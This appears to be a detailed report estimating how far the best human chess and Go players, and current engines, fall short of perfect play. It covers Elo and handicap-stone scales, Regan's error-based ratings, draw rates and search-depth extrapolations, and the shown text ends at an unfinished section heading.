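# How far the best human chess and Go players are from perfect play

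## What is being estimated, and in what units

Chess and Go are two-player games without dice or hidden cards, and perfect play exists in both. A perfect player never gives up the best result they can still force. Nobody fully knows how to play either game this way. The best humans fall short of it, and people usually picture the shortfall by imagining a match between a perfect player and the world champion and asking how large the gap would be.

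The headroom is the gap between the best human players and perfect play. Chess players measure it in Elo points, the units of their rating system. Go players measure it in handicap stones, which are stones the weaker player has on the board before the stronger player's first move. People devised both units to compare human players, and both give odd results when extended to perfect play.

### Perfect play, worked out backwards

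In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, that player loses, because either move leaves one or two. With four or five, the player to move wins by leaving three. With six, the player to move loses again, and the pattern continues for larger piles.

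Perfect moves can now be looked up. From five counters, taking two is perfect, but taking one is a mistake because it turns a win into a loss. From six counters, both moves are perfect because the position is already lost and neither can make it worse. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between losing moves, even when one would give a fallible opponent more trouble. Rival definitions of the optimal player arise from this gap.

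The same reasoning applies to chess in principle. Either one side can force a win from the starting position or both sides can force at least a draw. *Tactics versus strategies* (Hamkins, 2025) calls this the fundamental theorem of finite games. (A "position" here includes some history as well as the pieces, because castling rights and repetition depend on earlier moves.) Go allows a finer measure because games end in a score. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) defines the value of an empty board as Black's winning margin when both sides play optimally. Perfect play in Go can therefore mean never losing a point, which is stricter than never losing a won game.

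Researchers who solve games distinguish three levels of solution, which *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) restates. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves that result, and a strong solution gives an optimal strategy from every legal position. A weak solution could be inadequate for measuring headroom. If chess is a draw, as most people suspect, a weak solution guarantees a draw but might not provide a way to exploit human blunders. Winning after an opponent's mistakes requires knowing how to play the resulting positions correctly.

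### How much of chess and Go anyone has solved

For chess endings with few pieces, programmers have carried out the backwards calculation. They start from checkmates and known wins, step back a move at a time, and store the correct result of every position in a tablebase. *Op1*, an announcement from the chess site Lichess, puts the number of legal positions at about 4.2×10^14 with seven pieces and about 3.8×10^16 with eight. The seven-piece tables are complete. The eight-piece tables that Lichess put online cover only endings where a white and a black pawn block each other's path. These make up 1.3% of the eight-piece total, but roughly half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice.

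Full eight-piece tables are some way off. In May 2026, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, syzygy, the programmer behind the most widely used seven-piece tables, released software that could in principle build them on ordinary hardware. The full set would occupy 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and syzygy did not expect it before the end of 2030. After generating two of the 2,520 tables, syzygy was more optimistic about the computing time but still did not know who would store the files. Chess begins with 32 pieces and has about 4.8×10^44 legal positions.

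A proof from the starting position would not have to visit all of those positions. It needs only one good move per position for the side whose result is in question, but it must answer every legal reply by the other side, however bad. Even if the good moves were always guessed correctly, a very rough calculation puts the minimum at a few times 10^22 positions. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported in 2007 that Jonathan Schaeffer had proved checkers to be a draw, after 18 years of computing. Elon Musk predicted in September 2026 that chess would also be solved one day, arguing that hardly any of its moves are sensible. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, grants that strong programs already discard most moves early, but objects that "solved" means a mathematical determination of the result. That objection seems right. Discarding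 bad moves helps a program play well, but a proof still has to refute them.

Exact solutions stop much earlier in Go. Kharma and Schintke's solver, released in October 2026, handles boards of up to 30 intersections. With perfect play, Black wins by all 25 points on 5×5 but by only 4 on 5×6. The work grows roughly tenfold for every two or three added intersections, and Kharma and Schintke consider even 6×6 out of reach without a qualitative advance. If the trend held up to the 361 intersections of a full board, which is a wild extrapolation, the work would grow by a factor of more than 10^100.

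Perfect play also depends on the rules. On a 4×7 Go board, it is worth 28 points to Black under a simplified rule for repeated positions, but only 12 under the superko rule, which forbids recreating any earlier whole-board position. Good approximations exist for some boards where perfect play has not been proved. The opening books computed with KataGo, an open-source engine (a program that plays the game), may be close to optimal on 7×7, though its maintainers describe 9×9 as much harder. For the full 19×19 board, estimates of perfect play have to rely on indirect evidence.

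### Elo points

An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If a player's opponent is rated D points higher, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. For D = 200 the power of ten is 10^0.5, about 3.16, so the weaker player expects 1/4.16, or 24%, and the stronger player 76%. For D = 800 it is 10^2, and the weaker player expects 1/101, just under 1%. A player who does better than expected gains points, and one who does worse loses them.

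An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the same as the chance of winning. A 76% score could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Among very strong chess players, it tends to be closer to the second case, and even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who keeps finding drawing moves.

Large gaps are also hard to measure directly. At 800 points the weaker side scores about one point in a hundred games, and at 1,200 points about one in a thousand. Long distances on the scale are therefore estimated through chains of players, each beating the next by a measurable amount. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, the formula puts A 400 points above C and predicts a score of 91%. Games between A and C would be needed to test that prediction, which assumes that the odds multiply along the chain. An estimate that puts perfect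 play many links above the best human depends on this assumption at every link.

The zero point of a rating scale is also arbitrary. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Whoever runs a list therefore has to choose its level. SCCT, an older engine list, did this by setting the program Shredder 13 at exactly 3300. Two ratings are comparable only if games connect the players, directly or through common opponents. Grandmasters get their official ratings from games against people, and engines get theirs from games against other engines. Few serious games link the two groups, so their ratings can be compared only roughly.

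The volunteer testers of CCRL publish several engine rating lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports Stockfish 18 at 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces, and at 3829 on the list for Chess324, another shuffled format, a difference of 264 points. The opponents, the starting positions and the level of the list all affect the rating, and Banks strongly advises readers to consult other lists too.

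Elo ratings also don't account for the moves played. *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (Koppe, 2017) describes computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot's complaint that a player can win while playing poorly if the opponent plays worse. Ratings drift over the years too, so the same rating may represent different strengths in different decades.

### Stones, komi and points

Black has the advantage of moving first in Go, so White receives compensation points called komi, now about 6.5 to 7.5. In *Table*, on a Finnish-run Go site, antti (2020) uses komi to estimate the value of a single move. If Black passes on the first turn of an even game in which White has 6.5 points of komi, White effectively becomes the first player, and Black should have the 6.5 points instead for the game to be fair. Going from 6.5 points for White to 6.5 for Black is a 13-point change, so a move at the start of the game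 is worth 13 points, or twice the komi.

In a traditional one-stone handicap, the weaker player takes Black and White gets no komi, which is worth 6.5 points to Black, or half a move. A two-stone handicap also puts a second black stone on the board before White plays, as if White had passed once. This adds 13 points, for a total of 19.5 points, or one and a half moves. In general, a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ moves.

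Nominal handicaps are awkward to add because each is worth half a stone less than its number. Suppose A and B are evenly matched when B gets a one-stone handicap, and B and C are evenly matched when C gets one. A is then 6.5 + 6.5 = 13 points stronger than C, but a two-stone handicap would give C 19.5 points.

Two handicap stones are worth 18 points if the fair komi is 6, and 21 if it is 7. To check this, antti used KataGo's predictions of the final score and at first got 17.9 points. After a reader warned that these predictions become unreliable in lopsided positions, antti instead looked for the komi at which KataGo rated the game as even, and got 21.5. By the same method, each further stone added between 12.5 and 16.5 points, and nine stones came to 122.5. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, the American Go teacher Nate Morse put two stones at about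 18 to 18.5 points. Roughly 18 is a reasonable working figure, though it is at the low end of these estimates.

Points can also replace stones altogether. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, suggest ranking any player by the score handicap with which that player would win half the games. They model the chance of winning from a position, given x bonus points, as

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

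where α is the player's expected lead on the board and β measures how sharply each extra point shifts the odds. At x = −α the chance is exactly one half. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with points on the board in place of rating points. On a 7×7 board their networks put Black's expected lead at about 9 points, which matches the komi that strong players consider fair at that size.

Point handicaps come in much smaller steps than handicap stones, and they don't change the opening position. Morse practises this way, playing Black against KataGo with 35 extra points and an otherwise normal board. Points are also better than Elo for measuring distance from perfect play. The winning margin under perfect play from an empty board is a definite number, though nobody knows it, so the scale has a natural fixed point. Chess has no comparable scale, because its games have only three results and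 its traditional handicap, removing one of the stronger player's pieces, comes in large steps.

### Where the best players and engines stand

Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, the highest chess rating any human had achieved. In December 2026 he still leads the world list, but at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind (Schulz, 2026, *FIDE ratings*). The highest-rated player need not be the world champion. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) for August named Gukesh Dommaraju as the reigning champion. It therefore makes more sense to measure the distance to perfect play from the top rating than from the titleholder's.

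Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, led the standard chess blitz list of CCRL (2026) in May with a rating of 3792. The list is based on nearly two million games among 2,782 programs. Newer versions have come out since, and Stockfish 19 entered CCRL's testing in September. The top engines have close ratings. On Banks's Fischer random list, for example, Reckless 0.9.0 is rated 4101, eight points above Stockfish 18, and that gap is within the margin of error.

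Stockfish's rating of 3792 is 988 points above Carlsen's 2804. Under the rating formula, Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games against Stockfish. But his rating comes from long games and Stockfish's from games of a few minutes, on two scales that are barely linked, so the gap could easily be off by a hundred points or more in either direction.

This report has no comparable pair of numbers for Go, so the evidence here is from handicap games. Morse describes Shin Jinseo as the world number one by a significant margin, and as more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess. Morse also says that FineArt, a program that professionals can challenge online, gives them two stones and still wins around 90% of the games, which are casual and played at a minute a move. In a serious match in July 2026, Shin, also receiving two stones, won two of three games against KataGo.

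Large skill gaps in either game are easier to measure in fixed steps, called skill levels here. In chess, a skill level is 200 Elo points, the gap at which the stronger player scores 76%. In Go, it is one handicap stone, worth about 13 points, except that the first stone is worth only half that. The levels are not interchangeable between games, because a chess level is defined by the score between two players and a Go level by the size of a head start. Carlsen is about five levels below the top engine on CCRL's blitz list, if human ratings can be compared with CCRL's.

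## The view that perfect chess lies not far above today's engines

If the top engine is about five skill levels above Carlsen, perfect play is at least about five levels above him. Some people think perfect play is only a little stronger than the engine, and most of their estimates put it between 3,600 and 4,000 Elo. They base this on how rarely strong players make mistakes and how often they draw. The bottom of that range is below the 3,792 that CCRL gives Stockfish 17.1, so part of the disagreement is about rating scales rather than chess.

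### From mistakes to a rating

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measures chess skill from the moves people play instead of their results, often to test allegations that a player cheated with an engine. Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain around 1,500 decisions, which make a much better sample. Because error rates fall as ratings rise, one can also estimate the rating of perfect play by extending the trend to zero errors.

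Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the engine Rybka 3 to measure players' errors. It searched each position to a depth of 13 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and gave each reasonable move a value in pawns. If the best move is worth +0.48 and the player chooses one worth −0.27, the error is 0.75. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight turns of every game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

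Players at every level make larger errors when one side is already ahead, probably because small differences matter less to them in such positions. Regan and Haworth therefore also scaled the errors, valuing an advantage x as ln(1 + x). A slip from +1 to 0 then counts as an error of 0.69, while a slip from +2 to +1 counts as only 0.41.

The games came from three periods between 1976 and 2009, and both players in each game were rated close to the same multiple of 100. Each sample had about 5,000 to 25,000 turns. In the 2006–2009 games, players rated 1600 chose Rybka's first move 42.9% of the time and had an average scaled error of 0.137 pawns per move. At 2700 the figures were 56.3% and 0.056. The relationship between rating and these two measures barely changed between periods, which Regan and Haworth took as evidence that ratings had not inflated.

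Average error depends partly on how hard the positions are, so Regan and Haworth fitted a model of how players choose. Each move gets a weight y that shrinks as its scaled error δ grows:

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The number s measures how well a player tells slightly inferior moves apart, and c measures how reliably the player avoids bad ones. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with weight y has probability p₀^(1/y), and the probabilities add up to one. If there are only two moves and the second has a weight of ½, its probability is p₀², so the split is about 62% to 38%. With the fitted values, this split occurs when the second move is an error of about 0.04 pawns for 2700 players and about 0.07 pawns for 1600 players.

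Regan and Haworth gave no rating for perfection. That came in a follow-up by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. They used the fitted model to predict how large an error players of each rating would make on one common set of positions, which removes the differences in difficulty. The predicted error fell from 0.0883 at 2200 to 0.0572 at 2700, and a straight line through six such points gave

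rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

Each additional hundredth of a pawn in average error lowers a player's rating by about 154 points, and zero error corresponds to a rating of 3571. In a magazine profile, *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Regan rounded the model's estimate to 3600 and described engines rated 3200 and 3300 as already close to it.

The line fits its six data points well, but they span only 500 rating points, and it puts perfect play another 871 beyond the last of them. The estimate also relies on Rybka's evaluations. Regan and Haworth cite one of Rybka's designers, whose estimates imply that at this depth it played at about 2650 to 2700, no stronger than the best players in the sample.

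### What zero error measures

Regan has repeated the exercise with better engines and far more data. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) used 2.9 million positions, with Stockfish 7 and Komodo 10 as judges. *A Strange Horizon* (2019) used 10.6 million moves. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan looked at agreement with the engine as well as error, and his lecture notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), added fits to recent tournament games. The answers vary widely:

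| Source | Standard of perfection | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regan and colleagues | No error, scaled | 3571 |
| *When Data Serves Turkey* | No error, unscaled | 3200 at most |
| *When Data Serves Turkey* | No error, scaled | Near 3400 |
| *A Strange Horizon* | No error, scaled, straight line | Under 3300 |
| *A Strange Horizon* | No error, scaled, curve | About 3500 |
| *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* | Always the engine's first choice | About 5400 |
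| *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* | Always one of its top three choices | About 4000 |
| *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* | No error, scaled, straight line, late 2024 games | 3193 |

Several of these ratings are too low to be right. The engines in the 2016 study had CCRL ratings of 3337 and 3354, which were higher than the rating the unscaled fit gave for perfect play. Scaling the errors raised the estimate by about 200 points and removed the contradiction. But the unscaled line had already fitted the data extremely well, and Regan remarked that he could have stopped there and announced 3200 as the rating of perfect play. In 2019, replacing a straight line with a gentle curve changed the estimate by about another 200 points. A good fit to data from human players evidently isn't enough to determine the rating of perfect play.

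The 5400 figure looks like an outlier, but it assumes that a perfect player would always choose the same move as one engine. Many positions have several perfect moves, and an engine may list any of them first. Top engines agree with each other on only 75–80% of moves at Regan's settings. On the line that reaches 5400, those rates correspond to roughly 3800 and 4100, close to the usual range. This is only a plausibility argument, since nobody knows how often a perfect player would agree with Stockfish.

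A commenter on the 2016 post, clumma, raised a more basic objection: the zero-error rating might just be the judge's own rating. Regan replied that it estimates perfect play as the engine sees it, and that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered it. That answers the simplest form of the objection, since Rybka, playing at about 2700, produced an estimate of 3571, while the judge in the 2025 notes plays at about 3100 to 3200 and produced 3193 in one fit. But if the method measured a fixed property of chess, the estimates should converge as engines and searches improve, ideally to a value no lower than the ratings of existing engines.

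One problem is that the evaluating engine cannot identify a move better than its own. When all the moves in a position get their values from one search, a perfect player who finds a better move that the engine missed is marked as making an error. Other methods allow a player to do better than the evaluating engine predicted, so the measured error can fall below zero. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) measured expected losses in more than 200 million moves from games between engines. The best version of Stockfish had an expected loss of −0.29 points per game, where a win is worth one point. Ismail attributes this to the top engines being stronger than the engines evaluating them. Zero error on such a scale can't represent perfect play, because a strong enough player can score below it.

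Regan's best defence, in *A Strange Horizon*, is that a line fitted only to players rated 1500 to 2500 gives the same zero-error rating as the full data. The engine is far stronger than any of these players, so its evaluations of their moves are hard to dispute. This answers the worry that errors by a weak engine distort the data. But the estimate still assumes that the line stays straight for nearly 800 points past 2500, and no human has ever had a rating in the upper half of that range.

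By 2025 Regan himself was cautious about the extrapolation. He wrote in his lecture notes that the method cannot resolve ratings above about 3100 and that any higher estimate needs other evidence. He still treated 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for perfect play, but supported it mainly with an argument about draws.

### How draws hold ratings down

Suppose an engine never beats a perfect player, draws a share d of the games and loses the rest. Its expected score is d/2. The Elo formula, solved for the rating difference, then gives

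gap = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

If the engine draws 90% of the games, d is 0.9 and the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.1/0.9), or about 35 points.

| Games drawn with a perfect player | Expected score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 20% | 10% | 382 |
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 2% | 1% | 798 |

An engine could lose half its games to a perfect player, draw the other half, and still be less than one skill level behind. Draws also kept the gap small in a real match. In December 2017 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Regan noted in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) that this seemingly lopsided score amounts to a rating difference of only 100 Elo points.

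The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on the rating of perfect play if any rated player can occasionally draw against it. Regan and colleagues defended their figure of 3571 by supposing that a 2800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent. That is a 1% score, so the opponent could not be rated above about 3600. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Regan made the same argument using Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, as the example.

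Even a world champion may not be able to draw one game in fifty against perfect play. On the ratings given earlier, Carlsen would draw about one game in 150 against Stockfish 17.1 and lose the rest. So if CCRL's ratings are on the human scale, the best human already falls short of one draw in fifty against an imperfect engine. Regan's answer is that CCRL's ratings are too high. In 2017 he preferred those of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which rated Stockfish at 3226 when CCRL rated a version of it above 3400. Lowering today's engine ratings by about 200 points would make the 3600 ceiling possible, but only barely.

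Engines are better than humans for estimating the rating of perfect play because they play much closer to perfection. In 2017 Regan proposed that the best engine of the day, with a little randomness added to its choice of moves, could score at least 10–15% against any opponent. Without the randomness, an opponent who could predict every move could steer toward a position that the engine was bound to misplay. For an engine rated 3226, a 10–15% score puts the rating of perfect play between about 3530 and 3610.

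Regan also said that a program scoring over 90% against a randomized Stockfish 8 would refute the proposal. Stockfish's CCRL rating has since risen from above 3400 to 3792. The two figures come from different years and possibly different lists, but taken at face value, they imply that the older version would score only about 10% against the newer one. An existing engine may therefore be close to refuting the 2017 proposal.

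In the 2025 notes, Regan makes a bolder claim about newer engines. He calls a way of playing "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, and he thinks it plausible that the best current engines meet this standard, given two hours a game and slight randomization. A 25% score corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, so if Stockfish 17 is top-class, perfect play is rated no higher than the 3800s.

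This is the best argument for a low ceiling because it doesn't rely on extrapolating beyond the data. But there is no perfect player to test it against. The estimated ceiling has also risen by more than 200 points since 2017 as the engines it is based on have improved, which would happen if the early versions had underestimated the gap. The 25% claim will be in doubt if a later program scores clearly more than 75% against Stockfish 17 under the same conditions.

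### A player who can always hold

Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, reaches a similar figure with a shorter argument. Much of *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) is a conversation with ChatGPT, but the closing paragraph gives his own view. He argues that chess is essentially a draw, so a computer that calculates deeply enough can always get at least a draw and nobody can beat it. He estimates that this happens at an Elo rating of around 4000.

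The reasoning does give a kind of ceiling. If a player can always draw, even a perfect opponent can score no more than half against it, so their games can't show that the opponent is stronger. (The opponent might still get a higher rating by beating weaker players more often.) But the argument doesn't support a particular number, since it would work just as well with 3700 or 5000, and Friedel offers 4000 only as an estimate. A reader, jbuczyna, replied with a ceiling of 3700 to 3800, based on how draw rates rise with engine strength.

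On CCRL's scale, Friedel's figure of 4000 would be 208 points above Stockfish 17.1. If that figure is right, Stockfish would draw about 46% of its games against a perfect player and lose the other 54%. That draw rate is very close to Regan's top-class standard.

Correspondence chess offers the best evidence that players can approach a level where nobody wins. Players have days for each move and may consult engines, so their moves should be at least as good as an engine's at normal speed. According to the American correspondence league CCLA, draws made up 75% of the games in the 25th world championship final and 93% in the 30th. The share then fell slightly, to 89% (121 of 136 games) in the 31st and 88% (119 of 136) in the 32nd.

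The drop in the 32nd final is misleading. One competitor lost 13 of 16 games, and the others drew at least 116 of the 120 games they played with each other, or about 97%. The 34th final began in December 2024, and 54% of its games had finished by the time of Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), all of them drawn. Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since players tend to agree draws early in quiet positions and play on when one side still has winning chances. Readers commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discuss a scoring system that would split the points 3–1 in a drawn game if one side finished with more material.

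Top correspondence players draw 97% of their games with each other, but they would probably draw less often against a perfect player. Some of their draws may be games in which one player made a losing mistake and the other didn't notice, since two people who consult similar engines are likely to miss the same things. A perfect opponent would notice every such mistake. Drawing 97% of games against a perfect player would put them only about 10 Elo points behind, so the real gap is probably larger.

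Engine events are harder to interpret because programmers and organizers both try to avoid draws. In 2012 Regan noted that 22 of the 36 games at a recent World Computer Chess Championship had a winner, even though his method rated the play above 3000. He suggested that this was due to the "contempt" setting, which makes an engine treat its own position as slightly better than it is and turn down easy draws. In the 2017 AlphaZero match, 72% of the games were drawn, even though Stockfish ran in a configuration that many critics thought had weakened it.

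TCEC has the engines start from preselected openings, some of which favour one side. In the final of its 2016 championship, Stockfish beat Houdini 54.5–45.5, and Black won none of the 100 games. Commenting under *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan said that White often comes out of the opening about 0.30 pawns ahead, and that some of the TCEC games he looked at had started with twice that advantage. White may win such games only because Black started in a bad position. The share of decisive games in these events is therefore poor evidence of how often an engine would lose from the normal starting position.

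Engines that nearly always draw from the normal starting position may still differ a good deal in skill, and lopsided openings reveal the difference. People who think perfect play is far above today's engines can cite this as evidence, but those who think it is close can accept the point and keep their estimate. Regan wrote in 2012 that perfect play almost certainly leads to a draw, even after a few small slips. If so, a player can make some mistakes from the normal starting position and still draw, and a perfect player gains no Elo points from understanding the game better than an opponent whose mistakes stay within that margin.

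## The view that perfect chess lies thousands of points higher

The top of Regan's range for perfect play is 4,000, and Friedel's upper limit is about the same. Others put perfect play above 5,000 or even near 7,000, which would leave the best engines further from perfection than Carlsen is from the engines. They get these figures by extending a straight line through data on search depths or draw rates. A different kind of calculation, which starts from players who choose their moves at random, gives much larger numbers, but only as upper limits.

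### Ceilings from random play

A player who picks legal moves at random has a very small chance of getting through a whole game without a mistake. Rutman (2021) uses this in *God's Chess Rating* to argue that even God would have a finite rating. The reasoning is the same as in Regan's one-draw-in-fifty argument, but the random player's score is far smaller.

To put a number on the gap between random and perfect play, suppose that each position offers 35 legal moves, only one of them keeps the draw, and a game lasts 40 moves. The chance of finding all 40 is 1 in 35^40, or about 1 in 6×10^61. A draw is worth half a point, so

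gap = 400 × log₁₀(2 × 35^40) ≈ 24,825

The answer is the same if chess is a forced win instead of a draw, because the random player then scores a full point for a perfect game instead of half a point, but only when it has the winning colour, which is half the time.

The calculation also requires a rating for the random player. In a tournament of more than 50 mostly eccentric programs, the one that moved at random was rated 477, which puts the ceiling for perfect play at about 25,300 (or 24,997 if the probabilities are rounded first). The 477 is probably far too high, since the same tournament rated Stockfish at only 2708, below many grandmasters. But lowering the random player's rating to −300 would only reduce the ceiling to about 24,500.

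The number of plausible moves matters much more. If a player avoids absurd moves and chooses at random among three sensible ones, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(2 × 3^40), or about 7,754 points. Nobody has rated such a player, but Carlsen is almost certainly stronger, so adding his peak rating of 2882 gives a ceiling of about 10,600. With two sensible moves per position, the ceiling would be about 7,800. Both figures assume that a drawing move is always among the sensible ones, but sometimes the only move that saves a game looks absurd, and this player would never choose it.

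The two ceilings also rise with game length. Olson (2014), in *Chess tournament games and Elo ratings*, found that games between evenly matched people last about 45 moves and badly mismatched ones about 38. Engine games are longer because engines seldom blunder early. About four million of them on the server Schach.de averaged 64 moves, which would raise the ceilings to about 40,100 and 15,200. In fastgm's *Doubling of time control*, the engine Komodo averaged about 90 moves a game against itself with no resignations or early draws, which would raise the ceilings to about 56,200 and 20,200.

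The average game length isn't really the right input, though. If half the games lasted 20 moves and half lasted 60, the average would still be 40, but nearly all of the sensible player's draws would come from the short games. The gap would be about 4,060 points instead of 7,754.

A perfect player who wanted to win could instead prolong the game to give the opponent more chances to go wrong. Each extra move adds 618 points to the ceiling from random play and 191 to the one from sensible play. Stockfish's *Useful data* describes a collection of a few million games, the longest of which lasted 902 plies, or 451 moves. At that length, the ceiling from sensible play would be about 89,000. A ceiling calculated for a 40-move game therefore doesn't apply to a player who can keep the game going for hundreds of moves.

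Turning these tiny scores into ratings is also a problem, because ratings that far apart come from chains of players, and a chain could produce a larger gap than direct games between the players at its two ends would. Even if the ceilings were correct, perfect play could still be at 3,600, so they can't show that it is thousands of points higher.

### A straight line through search depth

The estimate near 7,000 comes from a 2013 experiment by Ferreira, who had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself, with each side searching to a fixed depth between 6 and 20 plies. Ferreira used the results to calculate the rating differences between depths, and put depth 20 at about 2894 by comparing the engine with grandmasters. Each extra ply was worth 66.3 Elo points.

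A 40-move game has 80 plies. If an engine that searches 80 plies can see to the end of the game, and every ply past the twentieth is still worth 66.3 points, then

rating = 2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6,872

With 64-move games, the same line reaches 10,054. Ferreira's data stop at 20 plies, so three quarters of the 80-ply line is extrapolated.

Later tests covered part of that range. In October 2016 Andreas Strangmüller, who calls himself fastgm, published a series of 3,000-game matches between two copies of Komodo 9.3, one with twice as much time as the other. The Chess Programming Wiki identifies him as the tester. He also posted the average search depths, so the gain per ply can be calculated.

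| Seconds per game, faster v slower copy | Average depth of slower copy | Elo gained | Elo per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 v 20 | 17.4 | 144 | 73 |
| 20 v 40 | 19.1 | 133 | 67 |
| 40 v 80 | 20.7 | 112 | 61 |
| 80 v 160 | 22.5 | 101 | 52 |
| 160 v 320 | 24.3 | 93 | 46 |
| 320 v 640 | 26.3 | 73 | 36 |
| 640 v 1,280 | 28.1 | 59 | 31 |
| 1,280 v 2,560 | 29.9 | 51 | 27 |

Up to about 20 plies, Komodo's gains are close to Ferreira's 66.3 points per ply, which suggests that Ferreira measured the slope correctly. By 30 plies, the gain has dropped by more than half. From the top row to the bottom, it shrinks by about 8% per ply. If Houdini's gain had started at 66.3 and shrunk at that rate, the 60 plies from depth 20 to depth 80 would have added roughly 800 points instead of 3,978, and the estimate for perfect play would be about 3,700.

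Depth is also a poor unit for comparing engines. A modern engine discards most moves early, so a search to "depth 49" looks that far ahead only along some lines. According to the Stockfish project, Stockfish 10 has to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach that depth. An engine that reported a depth of 80 at the start of a game wouldn't have checked every line to the end.

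The Komodo data don't give a firm limit either. A poster called Ajedrecista fitted a curve that levels off 863 points above the fastest setting and only 97 above the slowest one tested. Kai Laskos, who has run many such tests, put the slowest setting at 3,260 on CCRL's scale, so the curve implies a limit of about 3,360, which is below the ratings of today's engines. If each doubling adds 86% as many points as the one before, which is the average decline in the table, the limit is about 3,580.

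Laskos had earlier estimated, in *Doubling of time control* (2020), that Komodo would stop gaining and draw every game against itself at 3,700 to 3,800. In elpapa's thread *Perfect play*, Laskos recalled getting 4,450 by adding up Komodo's diminishing gains. The choice of curve changes the limit by more than a thousand points, and with some declining curves the total has no limit. If the gain from the nth doubling were proportional to 1/n, for example, the total would grow forever, though very slowly.

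### How much of the decline comes from draws

Extra thinking time may add fewer rating points because there is less left to find, or because draws keep the engine's improvement from showing in its rating. H. G. Muller, an engine programmer, illustrates the second effect in *Elo points gain from doubling time*. In his example, one engine wins 9.9% of its games against another, loses 0.1% and draws the rest. It wins 99 games for each loss, but its score is only 54.9%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 34 points. If the draws didn't count, the gap would be almost 800 points.

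*Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (2021) discusses games in which Stockfish 14 played itself with extra time for one side. About 85% of the early games at the fastest setting were drawn, which limits the possible gain from extra time to 53 Elo points. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair had tested the engine Gaviota by doubling the number of positions it examined. The gain per doubling fell much less when he left out the draws.

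Stockfish's developers have more recent figures from matches between versions 17 and 14, played from openings that favour one colour. Version 17 led by 165 points when each side had 10 seconds a game, and by 42 when version 14 had 40 seconds. Each of the two doublings in time was therefore worth about 62 points on average.

The developers also use a measure that mostly ignores draws. The engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed, and the measure compares the pairs of games that each engine won. It is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, where a 2–0 pair counts double and a level pair counts for neither side. A gain of 100 points therefore means that the ratio has improved tenfold. These are the gains per doubling for version 14 on both measures:

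| Time for version 14, in seconds | Elo, unbalanced openings | Elo, balanced openings | Pair measure, unbalanced | Pair measure, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 62 | 49 | 72 | 66 |
| 40 to 80 | 59 | 26 | 57 | 61 |
| 60 to 240 | 38 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| 240 to 480 | 42 | 12 | 48 | 53 |

(Version 17 had 10 seconds a game in the top two rows and 60 in the others.)

With balanced openings, the Elo gain from doubling the time falls by three quarters, from 49 points to 12, while the pair measure falls by only a fifth. At the longest setting about 92% of the pairs ended level, so the older engine's improvement could barely affect the score. Most of the decline in the balanced games therefore seems to come from draws. The pair measure also falls by about a third with unbalanced openings, so extra time is probably worth somewhat less as engines get stronger.

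This fits the idea that much chess skill is still undiscovered, but skill hidden by draws adds little to a rating. Even if the gain from each doubling of thinking time stopped shrinking, a million times more time, or about 20 doublings, would add 240 points at 12 per doubling or 840 at 42. That would raise Stockfish 17.1 from 3,792 to 4,032 or 4,632. Reaching 5,237 at 42 points per doubling would take about 34 doublings, or some 20 billion times the thinking time. The high estimates could still be right, because perfect play might need far more computation than that, but the gain per doubling would have to stop shrinking over a very large number of doublings.

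Ratings from Computer Chess Index (2026) also show the gap between versions of Stockfish shrinking as they get more time. Version 18 is 521 points above version 8 at 8 seconds a game, but 348 points above it at 60 seconds.

### Draw rates extended to 100%

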